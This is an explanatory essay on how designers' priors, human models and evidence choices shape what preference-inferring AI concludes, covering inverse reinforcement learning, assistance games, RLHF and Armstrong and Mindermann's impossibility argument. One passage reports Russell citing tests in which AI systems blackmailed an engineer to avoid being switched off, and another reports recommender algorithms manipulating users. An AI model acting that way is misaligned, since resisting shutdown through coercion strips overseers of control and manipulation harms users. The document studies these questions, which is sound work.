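# Designers' value judgements in machines that infer human preferences

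## How a machine infers preferences, and what its designer must choose first

A preference-inferring machine estimates what a person wants from what that person does, then acts on the estimate. Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the idea because people are bad at writing down their goals. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells a textbook case in which an engineer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the robot's best strategy is to repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. If the machine could work out from people's behaviour that they want a clean floor, nobody would have to state the goal exactly.

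The designer, who may be an engineer, a research group or a company, still has to build in a way of interpreting behaviour. This means choosing three things before the machine observes anyone: how probable each possible preference is at the outset, how preferences lead to behaviour (including how people make mistakes), and which behaviour the machine treats as evidence. People disagree about whether these choices are value judgements, and about whether a machine that relies on them defers to the person it serves or to its designer.

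### Inverse reinforcement learning and the assistance game

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a mathematical statement of how much each outcome or action is worth, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and searches for the reward function behind it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three early algorithms for this task. They also found that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, a difficulty that has stayed with the field. For instance, a function that values everything equally makes any behaviour optimal. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that the usual problem contains too little information to determine a single answer, so they had the machine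 keep a probability for every candidate reward function.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot which learns from someone's mornings that she wants coffee should want her to have coffee, rather than want it for itself. They also object that inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as if she acted alone and unobserved, so it doesn't allow for her teaching the robot. Their alternative is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which most later work calls the assistance game. Its two players, a human and a robot, receive the same payoff, which the human's reward function determines. Only the human knows that function, but both players know a prior distribution over the functions it might be. In each round they see the state of the world, act, and see each other's action.

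An example from the same paper shows what the game adds. A person wants some mix of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she were acting alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that assumes she is acting alone learns from the two paperclips only that θ is above one half, and from a uniform prior its average estimate becomes 0.75. It then makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. She therefore does better to make one of each, which loses her 0.04 now but leads the robot to make 50 of each, a gain of 3.2. In an assistance game, both sides can allow for this kind of signalling.

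Stuart Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* presents the assistance game as the precise form of three principles for beneficial machines, which the next section covers. In his description, the robot starts with a prior probability distribution over the human's payoff function and updates it by Bayes' rule as the two interact.

### Bayes' rule for preferences

Write R for a candidate reward function. Then

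P(R given behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour given R) × P(R)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The machine calculates the right-hand side for every candidate R and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled values are the probabilities it assigns to each R as a description of what the person wants.

P(R) is the prior, the probability of each reward function before the machine has seen any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir offer several options. A designer with no opinion can spread probability evenly over a range of rewards. One who thinks that most situations matter little to the person can choose a bell-shaped or sharply peaked curve around zero, and one who expects the person to have a few goals and be indifferent to much else can concentrate the probability at both ends of the range. A designer who states no prior may still be assuming one. Ramachandran and Amir prove that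 Ng and Russell's original algorithm, which mentions no prior, returns the most probable reward function under the sharply peaked prior, provided that the expert acts optimally and the machine knows the expert's whole policy.

The prior also fixes the hypothesis space, the set of reward functions that the machine can consider. Any reward function outside it has a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Early assistance games allowed about ten or fewer possible reward parameters. *AssistanceZero* (2025) enlarged the space to about 10^400, but the parameters still come from what the paper calls a predefined distribution.

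P(behaviour given R) is the likelihood, and the designer supplies it in the form of a human model, an assumed link from preferences to behaviour. The most common choice is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options more often and make random mistakes. For a choice among several options,

P(option a given R) = exp(R(a)/β) / [sum of exp(R(b)/β) over all options b]

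Here β is the randomness parameter. When β is near zero, the person almost always picks the best option, and when it is very large, she chooses almost at random. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this convention. Many other papers multiply by β instead of dividing by it, so in those papers a higher β means a more rational person.

Noisy rationality has some theoretical support. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it as the least committal distribution over choices for someone who settles, on average, for an option within a fixed margin of the best. Its convenience probably explains a good deal of its popularity. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still combines a prior, the Boltzmann model of noisy rationality and Bayes' theorem in the standard way. But Bayes' theorem does not require that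 model, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a designer can use a different model of the expert, which gives a different likelihood function.

Under noisy rationality, a person choosing between two options has at least an even chance of picking the one she values more, whatever the value of β. The model therefore rules out someone who does the thing she values less on most evenings.

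The designer must also decide what counts as behaviour. Jeon and colleagues list what designers have had machines learn from: demonstrations, comparisons between two courses of action, a push on a robot's arm, spoken instructions, the pressing of an off switch, and even shoes lined up by a door, which imply that someone cared enough to arrange them. To use any of these, the designer has to state which options the person was choosing from and which robot actions each option corresponds to. Pressing the off switch, for example, becomes a choice between whatever the robot was about to do and standing still from that moment on. Nobody observes the options the person had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about them can spoil the inference. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same scheme to demonstrations, comparisons,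 corrections and the off switch.

### One person, two human models

An example with invented numbers shows how much these choices matter. A woman eats cake on 7 evenings out of 10. The hypothesis space contains two reward functions. In one she wants cake, and in the other she wants to be healthy and would rather go without. The designer has no view on which is right, so he or she assigns each a prior probability of one half.

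Human model A allows only random mistakes. If she wants cake, she eats it with probability 0.8 on any evening, and if she wants health, she eats it with probability 0.2. This is noisy rationality with the gap in value between the options at about 1.4 times β. Human model B allows for temptation. The probability is still 0.8 if she wants cake, but it is 0.7 if she wants health. Noisy rationality cannot produce that 0.7 at any setting, so the designer of B has to add something to the model, such as a pull towards whatever is pleasant right now.

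Under A, an evening with cake is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as probable if she wants cake as if she wants health, and an evening without cake is 4 times as probable if she wants health. Seven evenings with cake and three without therefore favour cake by a factor of 4^7/4^3 = 256. Starting from even odds, the probability that she wants cake is 256/257, or 99.6%.

Under B, an evening with cake favours "wants cake" only by a factor of 0.8/0.7, about 1.14, because both kinds of person eat a lot of it. An evening without cake is stronger evidence the other way, since it has probability 0.2 if she wants cake and 0.3 if she wants health, a factor of 0.67. Multiplying together seven factors of 1.14 and three of 0.67 (unrounded) gives 0.75, so the probability that she wants cake is 0.75/1.75, or 43%.

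More data can push the two machines further apart. Suppose she keeps the same habits and eats cake on 70 evenings out of 100, which raises each factor to the tenth power. Under A, 256 becomes a number with 25 digits, and the probability that she wants cake is practically 1. Under B, 0.75 shrinks to 0.06, and the probability falls to 5.6%. This happens because model A favours the conclusion that she wants cake if she eats it on more than half of her evenings, while B favours it only above about 75%. If someone's habits lie between those two figures, one machine infers a cake lover and the other a struggling dieter, and more evenings of data strengthen both conclusions.

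The designer's other two choices also affect the answer. In the ten-evening example, if the designer assumes beforehand that only one person in ten wants cake, model A now gives a 96.6% probability that the person wants cake, and model B gives 7.7%. The prior affects the result more under B because ten evenings are weak evidence in that model, so its estimate stays close to the designer's initial 10%.

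The designer could instead keep the even prior and let the machine use more evidence. Suppose the woman says, "I wish I ate less cake," and the probability of that remark is 0.1 if she wants cake and 0.6 if she wants health, regardless of what she ate. The remark divides the odds by six, so the probability that she wants cake becomes 97.7% under A and 11.2% under B. A machine designed to learn from meals alone would ignore the remark. The 0.1 and the 0.6 are further assumptions in the human model, this time about how people talk.

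| Probability that she wants cake | Model A (random mistakes) | Model B (temptation) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cakes in 10 evenings, even prior | 99.6% | 43% |
| 70 cakes in 100 evenings, even prior | practically 100% | 5.6% |
| 7 cakes in 10 evenings, 10% prior | 96.6% | 7.7% |
| 7 cakes in 10 evenings, even prior, plus her remark | 97.7% | 11.2% |

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulated someone walking through a small grid of streets to find a place to eat. Their human model includes hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people give extra weight to rewards that are close in time: a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Someone like this can set out for the vegetarian café but go into the doughnut shop on the way. Over three trips, the simulated walker ended up at a doughnut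 shop twice and at the café once, and the inference gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. When they removed the time inconsistency from the model, the same three trips led to the inference that the walker preferred doughnuts and that the café visit was noise. The probability of 0.59 also rose as they lowered the prior probability that the walker's choices were very noisy.

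*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with higher stakes for the person, because the machine acts on its conclusion immediately. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. At a certain point, the only good move for the shape she wants is a block at the side, while for the other shape a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. She places a block at the side. A robot that models her as a near-perfect builder working alone then raises its probability for her shape from a prior of b to 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.3, the result is 46%, which is below one half, so the robot builds the other shape. Whenever b is below one third, the human can do nothing to prevent this, and assuming a more rational human does not help. The paper's second robot instead models her as choosing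 moves partly to inform it, and in this class of games it can identify the goal from one move, whatever its prior.

### Factual assumptions and value judgements

A factual assumption is one that observation could in principle confirm or refute. A value judgement here is a decision about what a person really wants or which of her actions count as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call a premise about the reward function or the human model a "normative assumption" if nobody can deduce it from observation. They offer a proof, which a later section examines, that behaviour cannot determine preferences without such an assumption.

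Much of what goes into the cake example is factual. A researcher could test whether the woman eats more cake when it is on the table, or whether she orders less of it when she has to decide in the morning. Her choices over the hundred evenings are also evidence about which of the two models fits better. They are about 18 times as probable under B as under A, because B includes a kind of person who eats cake on exactly 70% of evenings and A does not. So a designer who had chosen A could discover that it fits badly.

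In another model, C, she eats cake with probability 0.7 if she wants cake and 0.3 if she wants health. The hundred evenings are almost exactly as probable under C as under B (the ratio is 1.06), but a machine using C infers with certainty that she wants cake. Both models predict the 70 evenings with cake and the 30 without. They differ over which evenings were lapses. Under B, the machine infers that she wants health and failed 70 times to act on it, while under C she failed 30 times. Another year of dinners would not decide between the models. Her remark or signs of regret might, but only if the designer has already decided how far regret outweighs what she actually eats, which can't be settled by counting how often anything happens.

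Some of the designer's choices look factual but are partly value judgements. The 10% prior looks like a statistic about people like her, and a designer might commission a survey to estimate it. But the designer must first decide what counts as wanting cake. Counting people who buy it will give a different figure from counting people who say, on reflection, that they are glad they ate it.

### The same inference in language models

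Developers also infer human preferences when they adjust language models, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid annotators compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the procedure as inferring a hidden reward function from noisy human preferences. In one of its examples, an annotator compares two answers to the question of who is president of South Africa. The annotator prefers the answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source over the bare reply "Jacob Zuma". Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make such choices probable.

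The usual formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability of preferring one answer depend on the difference between the two scores. It is noisy rationality with two options and β set to 1. Under this model, an annotator picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the scores differ by one point and 88% of the time when they differ by two. This setup includes all of the designer's choices: the human model is Bradley–Terry, the evidence is whatever comparisons the developer paid for, and the hypothesis space is the scoring rules that the network can represent.

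When there are many annotators, the designer must also choose how to combine their answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooled comparisons do not yield a neutral human preference, since the single score depends on whom the developer sampled and how the training procedure weighs their answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and holds that annotators' answers often express no genuine preference. If that is right, the formula will return a reward function even though there may be none to find.

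Facts and values mix most visibly when developers try to correct for human error. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) drop the usual assumption that every annotator's answer is equally reliable. They use a language model to estimate how likely each answer is to reflect a cognitive bias, then treat suspect answers as more random, so they count for less. In their tests, they deliberately labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four, and their models still chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the ordinary way.

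Correcting some biases looks purely factual. Someone who thinks that a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller has made a mistake in probability that arithmetic can show. But the tendencies that Horter and colleagues say can pull answers away from people's stable or reflective intentions also include feeling losses more keenly than equal gains and disproportionately liking immediate rewards. Arithmetic can't show that a person who prefers an immediate pleasure has made an error. Horter and colleagues explicitly assume that true preferences lie beneath the expressed ones. A developer who applied their method to the woman with the cake would first have to decide whether her behavior in the evenings reveals her true preferences or only her expressed ones.

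## The case that such machines take their aims from people

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the best-known case that a preference-inferring machine pursues the aims of the people it serves, whatever its designer had to assume to build it. His case, set out in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, rests on three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible. At first, it is uncertain what those preferences are. Whatever it learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour. The assistance game, developed by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, puts these principles into mathematical form.

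### Why Russell rejects fixed objectives

Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people state an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. In October 2026 he told the news site The Information that a robot which can only roll around a lab can safely take orders to go to the lift or greet a visitor, because people can foresee most of what it might do. His remarks appear in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report whose title means "It is impossible to align AI fully with human interests". Russell thinks nobody can state a machine's objective completely enough once it has a wide choice of actions in the real world. He compares people who try with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that his food and his family did too.

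Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) gives a more everyday example. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, has often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that stopped to avoid touching something like a plastic bag. The car's programmers told it to avoid collisions, as most people would, but left out other things people want from a car.

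Russell's social media example is closer to preference inference. Recommendation algorithms typically maximize clicks, and he argues that they learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably. Like a machine that infers preferences, such an algorithm relies on what people do, but it treats the click as the goal, so it can succeed by changing the user instead of pleasing her. In Russell's design, a click would only be evidence about what she wants. He still lists as an open problem how to keep a machine from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

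Russell traces the mistake to researchers applying a definition of human intelligence to machines. Under this definition, people are intelligent to the extent that their actions achieve their objectives, but people have a right to pursue their own objectives and machines have none. In ERR's *TI pioneer*, a November 2026 interview with Estonia's public broadcaster, he said he had missed the flaw when he co-wrote the first edition of his standard AI textbook in 1994, even though the book already contained examples of it.

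Russell defends a machine that keeps allowing for the possibility that it is wrong about people's preferences. He does not promise that a machine built on his principles will get those preferences right. According to InternetUA, he now regrets having introduced the term "alignment" in 2014, because people take it to mean a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable.

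### "Whose values are you going to put in?"

One critic asked by what right a group of privileged Western scientists, Russell among them, should decide how machines develop human values. In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls this question a sign of the first and most common misunderstanding of his proposal. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine, had written that people have no agreed conception of the good life for machines to align with. Russell sent him the passage that answers the critic's question, and Gardels printed it with further replies in *Human-Compatible AI*.

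Part of Russell's answer is that he uses "value" as economists do, to mean something close to utility, a measure of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". In ordinary speech, values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas. Russell wants machines that bring him the right pizza and don't accidentally destroy the human race, and he prefers the word "preferences" because it carries fewer moral preconceptions.

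He replies that "putting in values" is the very mistake he wants designers to avoid, because values are so hard to get exactly right and an error could be catastrophic. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) supports him on how hard this is. It holds that most human values are implicit, meaning that people rely on them without being aware of it, and people can't program values they don't know they have.

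Russell would have the machine learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating its predictions as highly uncertain and incomplete. In principle it could keep a separate model for everyone on Earth. He points out that Facebook already maintained more than two billion profiles when he wrote, so the storage is feasible, though predicting clicks is very different from predicting which life someone would prefer. Separate models still answer the critic on one important point, because the machine can serve both a devout woman and her atheist neighbour, who want different lives, without Russell deciding which life is better.

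He also does not want to give machines an ethics for settling moral dilemmas. He writes that dilemmas, unlike the question of whether the human race should survive, have good arguments on both sides, and that machines could get most of them wrong without catastrophe for humanity.

Replacing "values" with "preferences" removes the designer's opinions about what a good life contains, but keeps the opinion that a machine ought to give people what they prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) treats the claim that preferences adequately represent human values as a core assumption that needs defending. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates Russell's three principles and describes the aim of maximizing people's utilities as the utilitarian perspective. A designer who thought that machines should promote health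 would build one that withheld cake from the woman who eats it on seven evenings out of ten, even if she really did prefer it.

Russell's first principle is a value judgement, and it gives the machine a fixed objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their robot always has the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human, and that only its knowledge of that reward changes. Russell's case still holds, because the designer decides that the machine will serve a person but leaves that person to decide what serving her involves.

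 Writing "clean floor" into a robot leaves her no such role.

The two roles can be hard to separate. In the interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell says that a machine would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as parents at some point do with a child, so that the person learns to manage alone. This fits the first principle if the person would, all things considered, prefer to stay capable. But the person has just asked for help, and the machine can set that request aside only if its designer has given it a human model that allows for requests that go against a person's deeper preferences.

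### Information that arrives while the machine runs

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell says the main difference between his design and a machine with a built-in goal is that, in his, information about preferences keeps flowing from people to the machine at "run-time". A sceptic might object that a prior over reward functions is only a more complicated built-in goal, because the machine could average the candidate functions, weighting each by its probability, and pursue the result. Russell accepts that this works if the uncertainty can never be resolved, but it fails if more evidence about the true objective may arrive.

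An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A household robot could repaint a woman's living room. Painting is worth 10 to her if she would like the new colour and −20 if she would hate it. The designer's prior gives a 60% chance that she would like it. On average, painting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a robot that has only this average as its goal does not paint. It has no reason to ask her either, because her answer could not change the fixed figure of −2. A robot that treats the 60% as uncertainty about what she would like can ask first. Suppose the interruption is worth −1 to her and she answers truthfully. The robot paints only if she says yes, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 on average.

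With these numbers, asking is the best policy for any prior between 10% and 95%. Two designers with priors of 20% and 90% would build robots that behave identically, since both robots would ask her and do what she says. This illustrates Russell's point, because her answer determines what the robot does, whichever designer built it. Outside that range, the designer's prior determines the robot's behavior. Above 95% it paints without asking, and below 10% it never raises the subject. Similar reasoning gives an uncertain machine a reason to let people switch it off, which a later section examines.

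Under the standard model, a more capable machine pursues a badly stated objective more effectively. Under Russell's, he says in a talk quoted by the UC San Diego Library, "the better the AI, the better the outcome", because a more capable machine is better at inferring and satisfying preferences. That depends on the machine's model of the human. In the cake example, more evenings of data made both machines more confident in their opposite conclusions.

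Russell thinks that learning from people is not enough by itself. He has spent much of 2026 warning about systems that learn by imitating what people write and say. In February he told Amitabh Sinha of the Indian Express, in *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, that such systems acquire human-like objectives "for themselves" rather than to further people's objectives. In Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he cites tests in which systems blackmailed an engineer who was about to switch them off. He attributes this behaviour to imitation, but the tests are evidence only of the behaviour itself. A machine built on his principles would learn that people want to stay alive and would help them do so, without acquiring its own wish to survive.

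### What the guarantee assumes about the prior

Russell claims a mathematical guarantee that a robot that solves the assistance game will leave people, on average, no worse off than they would be without it. The guarantee depends on "certain assumptions about the support and bias" of the robot's prior.

The support of a prior, also called its hypothesis space, is the set of reward functions that it does not rule out. Suppose the woman's living-room wall has pencil marks that record her children's heights, and every reward function in the painting robot's hypothesis space depends on colour alone. The robot asks about the colour, she says yes, and it paints over the marks. If she then shouts at it, the robot can only conclude that she dislikes the colour after all, or that the shout was noise. The robot did harm even though it asked and listened, because no answer of hers could raise the probability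 of a preference that the designer had left out.

Russell's essay doesn't define bias, but the natural reading is that a biased prior gives some preferences too much probability and others too little. Suppose 60% of households would like the new colour, but the designer's prior puts the figure at 97%. The robot now paints without asking. It calculates that this is worth 9.1 to the average household, but the true average is −2, so people would be better off without the robot.

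This kind of bias can't arise in the formal game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human's reward function is drawn at random from the same distribution the robot uses as its prior, so the prior is correct by construction. In a living room, the designer chooses the prior, and it may not match the woman's preferences.

The reply in *Human Compatible*, as Rohin Shah describes it in a review for the Alignment Newsletter, is that the machine should never give any hypothesis zero probability. It could start with fairly simple reward functions and add more when the existing ones explain the data badly, so that pencil marks could enter the calculation later. Shah thinks this could work in principle, but he doubts that it is computationally feasible and finds it unclear how it would handle preferences that change over time. He also calls the required model of how preferences lead to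 behaviour "extremely hard to get completely right". People might be able to correct mistakes in the model as they come up, since an uncertain machine accepts being shut down, but he doesn't find it obvious that this is enough.

### When people want different things

Modelling each person's preferences separately does not settle what the machine should do when one person's gain is another's loss. When Gardels argued that aligning machines with universal values must mean recognizing plural belief systems, Russell replied that a simple utilitarian machine, one that maximizes the sum of everybody's utilities, would do so. An action that affected only Chinese people would reflect their supposed communitarian values, and an action that affected only Americans their supposed individualism. Where the two groups conflict, he said, trade-offs are unavoidable, whether a machine, the UN, a company like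 Microsoft or even God is choosing. But he added that if someone's deeply held religious belief requires killing you, your right to life outweighs it "every time".

Adding up utilities does not guarantee this limit. Suppose a killing is worth 1 to each believer and the victim loses 1,000. A machine that adds up utilities prevents the killing if there are 999 believers and permits it if there are 1,001. Russell says the right to life limits the weight a belief can have, but if each believer's gain has any fixed weight above zero, enough believers will outweigh any finite loss. To protect life "every time", the designer has to add a rule that puts it ahead of such gains, however many people share them. Nearly everyone would endorse that rule, but it is a moral judgement about whose preferences count, and the machine did not infer it from the believers' behaviour.

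Adding people's utilities also requires a common scale. If the designer doubles all of one person's values and her randomness parameter β, noisy rationality predicts the same choices. Her choices therefore can't show whether she cares twice as much as her neighbour, but her values now count double in the sum. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists the comparison of preferences between people among the open problems, along with the preferences of evil individuals.

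Russell's remark about the UN and Microsoft is a good reply to anyone who thinks that preference-inferring machines create the problem. A parliament that sets a health budget trades some people's interests against others', and refusing to choose would also favour somebody. But the reply shows only that someone must make the judgement. Citizens can vote out a parliament, but not an engineer who writes a rule for adding up utilities. Russell has since co-authored a position paper, cited in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). According to its title, social choice should guide the handling of diverse human feedback. Social choice theory studies ways of combining many people's preferences into one decision. Using it would make the designer's rule easier to examine and contest, though someone would still have to pick the rule.

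Reviewers of *Human Compatible* make the same point. *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?* asks whom Russell means by "our" in "our preferences", and recommends that AI developers study the moral and political philosophy on the question. Shah discusses a dilemma from the book. If each machine is loyal to its owner, people who care little about others gain an advantage. For example, when Harriet is running late for a meeting with Ivan, her machine might make Ivan even later. If machines instead serve everyone impartially, they will leave to help the world's worst-off people, and nobody will buy one. The book calls this the Somalia problem. Shah is less worried than Russell about loyal machines, because once everyone has one, people may be able to penalize antisocial behaviour much as they do now.

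Russell's most recent statement leans towards impartiality. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports his proposal that AI systems stay uncertain about their goals and, when they lack information, put humanity's interests above those of an individual user. That default is plainly right when a user asks for help with a biological weapon. But such a default applies when the machine has too little evidence of what people want, so the designer, or whoever has authority over the designer, has to choose it.

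## The case that preferences cannot be inferred without value judgements

Russell wants machines to learn what people prefer from what people do. In a 2018 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a machine cannot learn this from behaviour alone. Even if it knew what a person would do in every possible situation, it could not tell what she wanted until somebody told it how her preferences produce her behaviour. They also argue that choosing the simplest explanation, the usual remedy for this kind of problem, does not work here.

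### Any preference can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two functions. Her reward function R gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. Her planner p, their term for the human model, takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what she does in every situation. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. If π is her actual policy, any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π is a possible explanation of her behaviour.

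They assume that the machine already knows π perfectly, so watching her for longer would add nothing. Listening to her would not help either, because what she says about her wishes is part of her behaviour, which π already covers.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function, only planners that could never have produced that behaviour.

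Suppose the woman who eats cake picks fruit when she orders groceries in the morning, but picks cake when both are on the table in the evening. A friend would probably say that she wants to be healthy and gives in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other explanations, which they call degenerate, that fit her choices equally well. The first has an indifferent planner, which ignores all rewards. The second has a greedy planner, which takes whatever is worth most right now, and a reward function that values whatever she does. The third has an anti-greedy planner, which takes whatever is worth least, and the same reward function with every sign reversed. The friend's explanation also still fits if its planner and rewards are both reversed in this way.

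| Explanation | Fruit, morning | Cake, morning | Fruit, evening | Cake, evening | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Highest reward in the morning, tastiest food in the evening |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | From a fixed list, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Highest reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Lowest reward |
| Reversed temptation | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Lowest reward in the morning, tastiest food in the evening |

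All five explanations predict the same choices, but a machine would treat her differently depending on which one it adopted. If it adopted the temptation explanation, it might keep cake out of the house. Under the indifferent explanation, nothing it did would matter to her. Under the greedy explanation, it would copy her choices, giving her fruit in the morning and cake in the evening, and under the anti-greedy one, it would do the opposite. If it adopted the reversed temptation explanation, it would give her cake whenever it could.

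In terms of Bayes' rule, the machine is missing the probability of each planner:

P(behaviour given R) = sum over all planners p of [P(behaviour given R and p) × P(p)]

The prior probability of each planner, P(p), does not come from the person's behaviour. A designer who assumes noisy rationality has in effect set it to 1 for one kind of planner and 0 for all others.

### Why choosing the simplest explanation does not help

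When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the explanation. Explanations that look contrived, such as a planner that ignores every reward, are very short by this measure, so the rule does not favour the temptation story.

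A few more instructions can turn a program for any explanation that fits, such as the temptation story, into any of the three degenerate explanations. Applying the program's planner to its reward function gives her policy π. The indifferent planner is then "do π, whatever the rewards", and the greedy planner's reward function is "1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else". If the extra instructions never add more than 200 bits (an invented figure), each degenerate explanation is at most 200 bits longer than the shortest explanation there is. A program for everything a person would ever do is presumably enormous, so 200 bits is a small difference.

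Reversing an explanation adds just as little complexity. The programmer puts a minus sign in front of every reward and makes the planner treat every reward as its opposite, and the two changes cancel out. Describing a woman as wanting to be healthy is therefore about as simple as describing her as wanting to be unhealthy but having a mind that works against her. Nobody would believe the second description, but they couldn't reject it for being much more complicated.

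Armstrong and Mindermann express the danger in terms of regret, which is how much worse the machine does than it could have done, by the person's true reward function. They draw on a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues about machines that observe a corrupted version of their reward. Whatever a machine in this position does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. For example, if a machine must serve the woman either cake or fruit, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, its regret can be at most 2. If it serves cake, its regret is 2 when cake is worth −1 to her and fruit is worth 1. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 in that case and in the opposite one, and no other policy has a lower worst-case regret.

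This theorem is about the worst case. A machine might serve the woman the right food by luck, but its designer could not assure her that it would without making an assumption about the planner.

### What Armstrong and Mindermann prove and what they conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour and that the three degenerate explanations fit. They also prove that these explanations are close to the shortest, and that a reward function and its negative are about equally simple. These last two results depend on the programming language used to measure length, because someone could invent a language that writes the temptation story as "0" and needs a very long program for everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it can convert one explanation into another with little code, but they admit that defining a reasonable language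 in general is a long-standing open problem. Ordinary programming languages should pass their test, since picking the largest of several numbers takes only a short loop.

They also consider measuring simplicity by running time as well as length. The indifferent planner still does well, because it takes no longer to run than π does. For the greedy and anti-greedy planners, they must also assume that a planner can read the program that computes the reward function. They only sketch the proof.

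A larger gap in the argument is that an explanation can be nearly the shortest without being nearly the most probable. The standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so an explanation that is 20 bits shorter than another is about a million times more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs allow the temptation story to be the shortest explanation, in which case this prior could strongly favour it over the degenerate ones. To rule this out, they need the explanations that people find reasonable to be considerably longer than the shortest ones. They state this as a conjecture and support it with three arguments.

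A reasonable explanation of a person's behaviour is more complex than the degenerate ones partly because human irrationality is complicated. In an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a judgement, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to include the size of such effects in every situation. The degenerate explanations need almost no detail about mistakes, because the person never makes any under the indifferent and greedy explanations, and everything she does is a mistake under the anti-greedy one.

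This argument is incomplete by itself. A program that reproduces her behaviour must already contain the effect of the anchoring, so the reasonable explanation is longer only if it takes extra information to say which part of her behaviour is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this extra information is needed, because human judgements about mistakes vary in ways that nobody could work out from the behaviour. They add that philosophers and economists have searched for a simple theory of rationality for thousands of years without success, though they call this indicative rather than a proof.

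The conjecture matters less for a reward function and its negative. Any difference of a few bits in their lengths comes from how the language writes a minus sign, not from anything about the woman.

### An explanation reflects the person who gives it

The argument about varying judgements links the mathematics to the designer most directly. Suppose that 1,024 reasonable explanations fit everything the woman does. Picking one takes ten yes-or-no decisions, and her behaviour settles none of them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) write in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that the planner and the reward function together contain strictly more information than the policy. Whoever chooses the explanation must supply the extra information.

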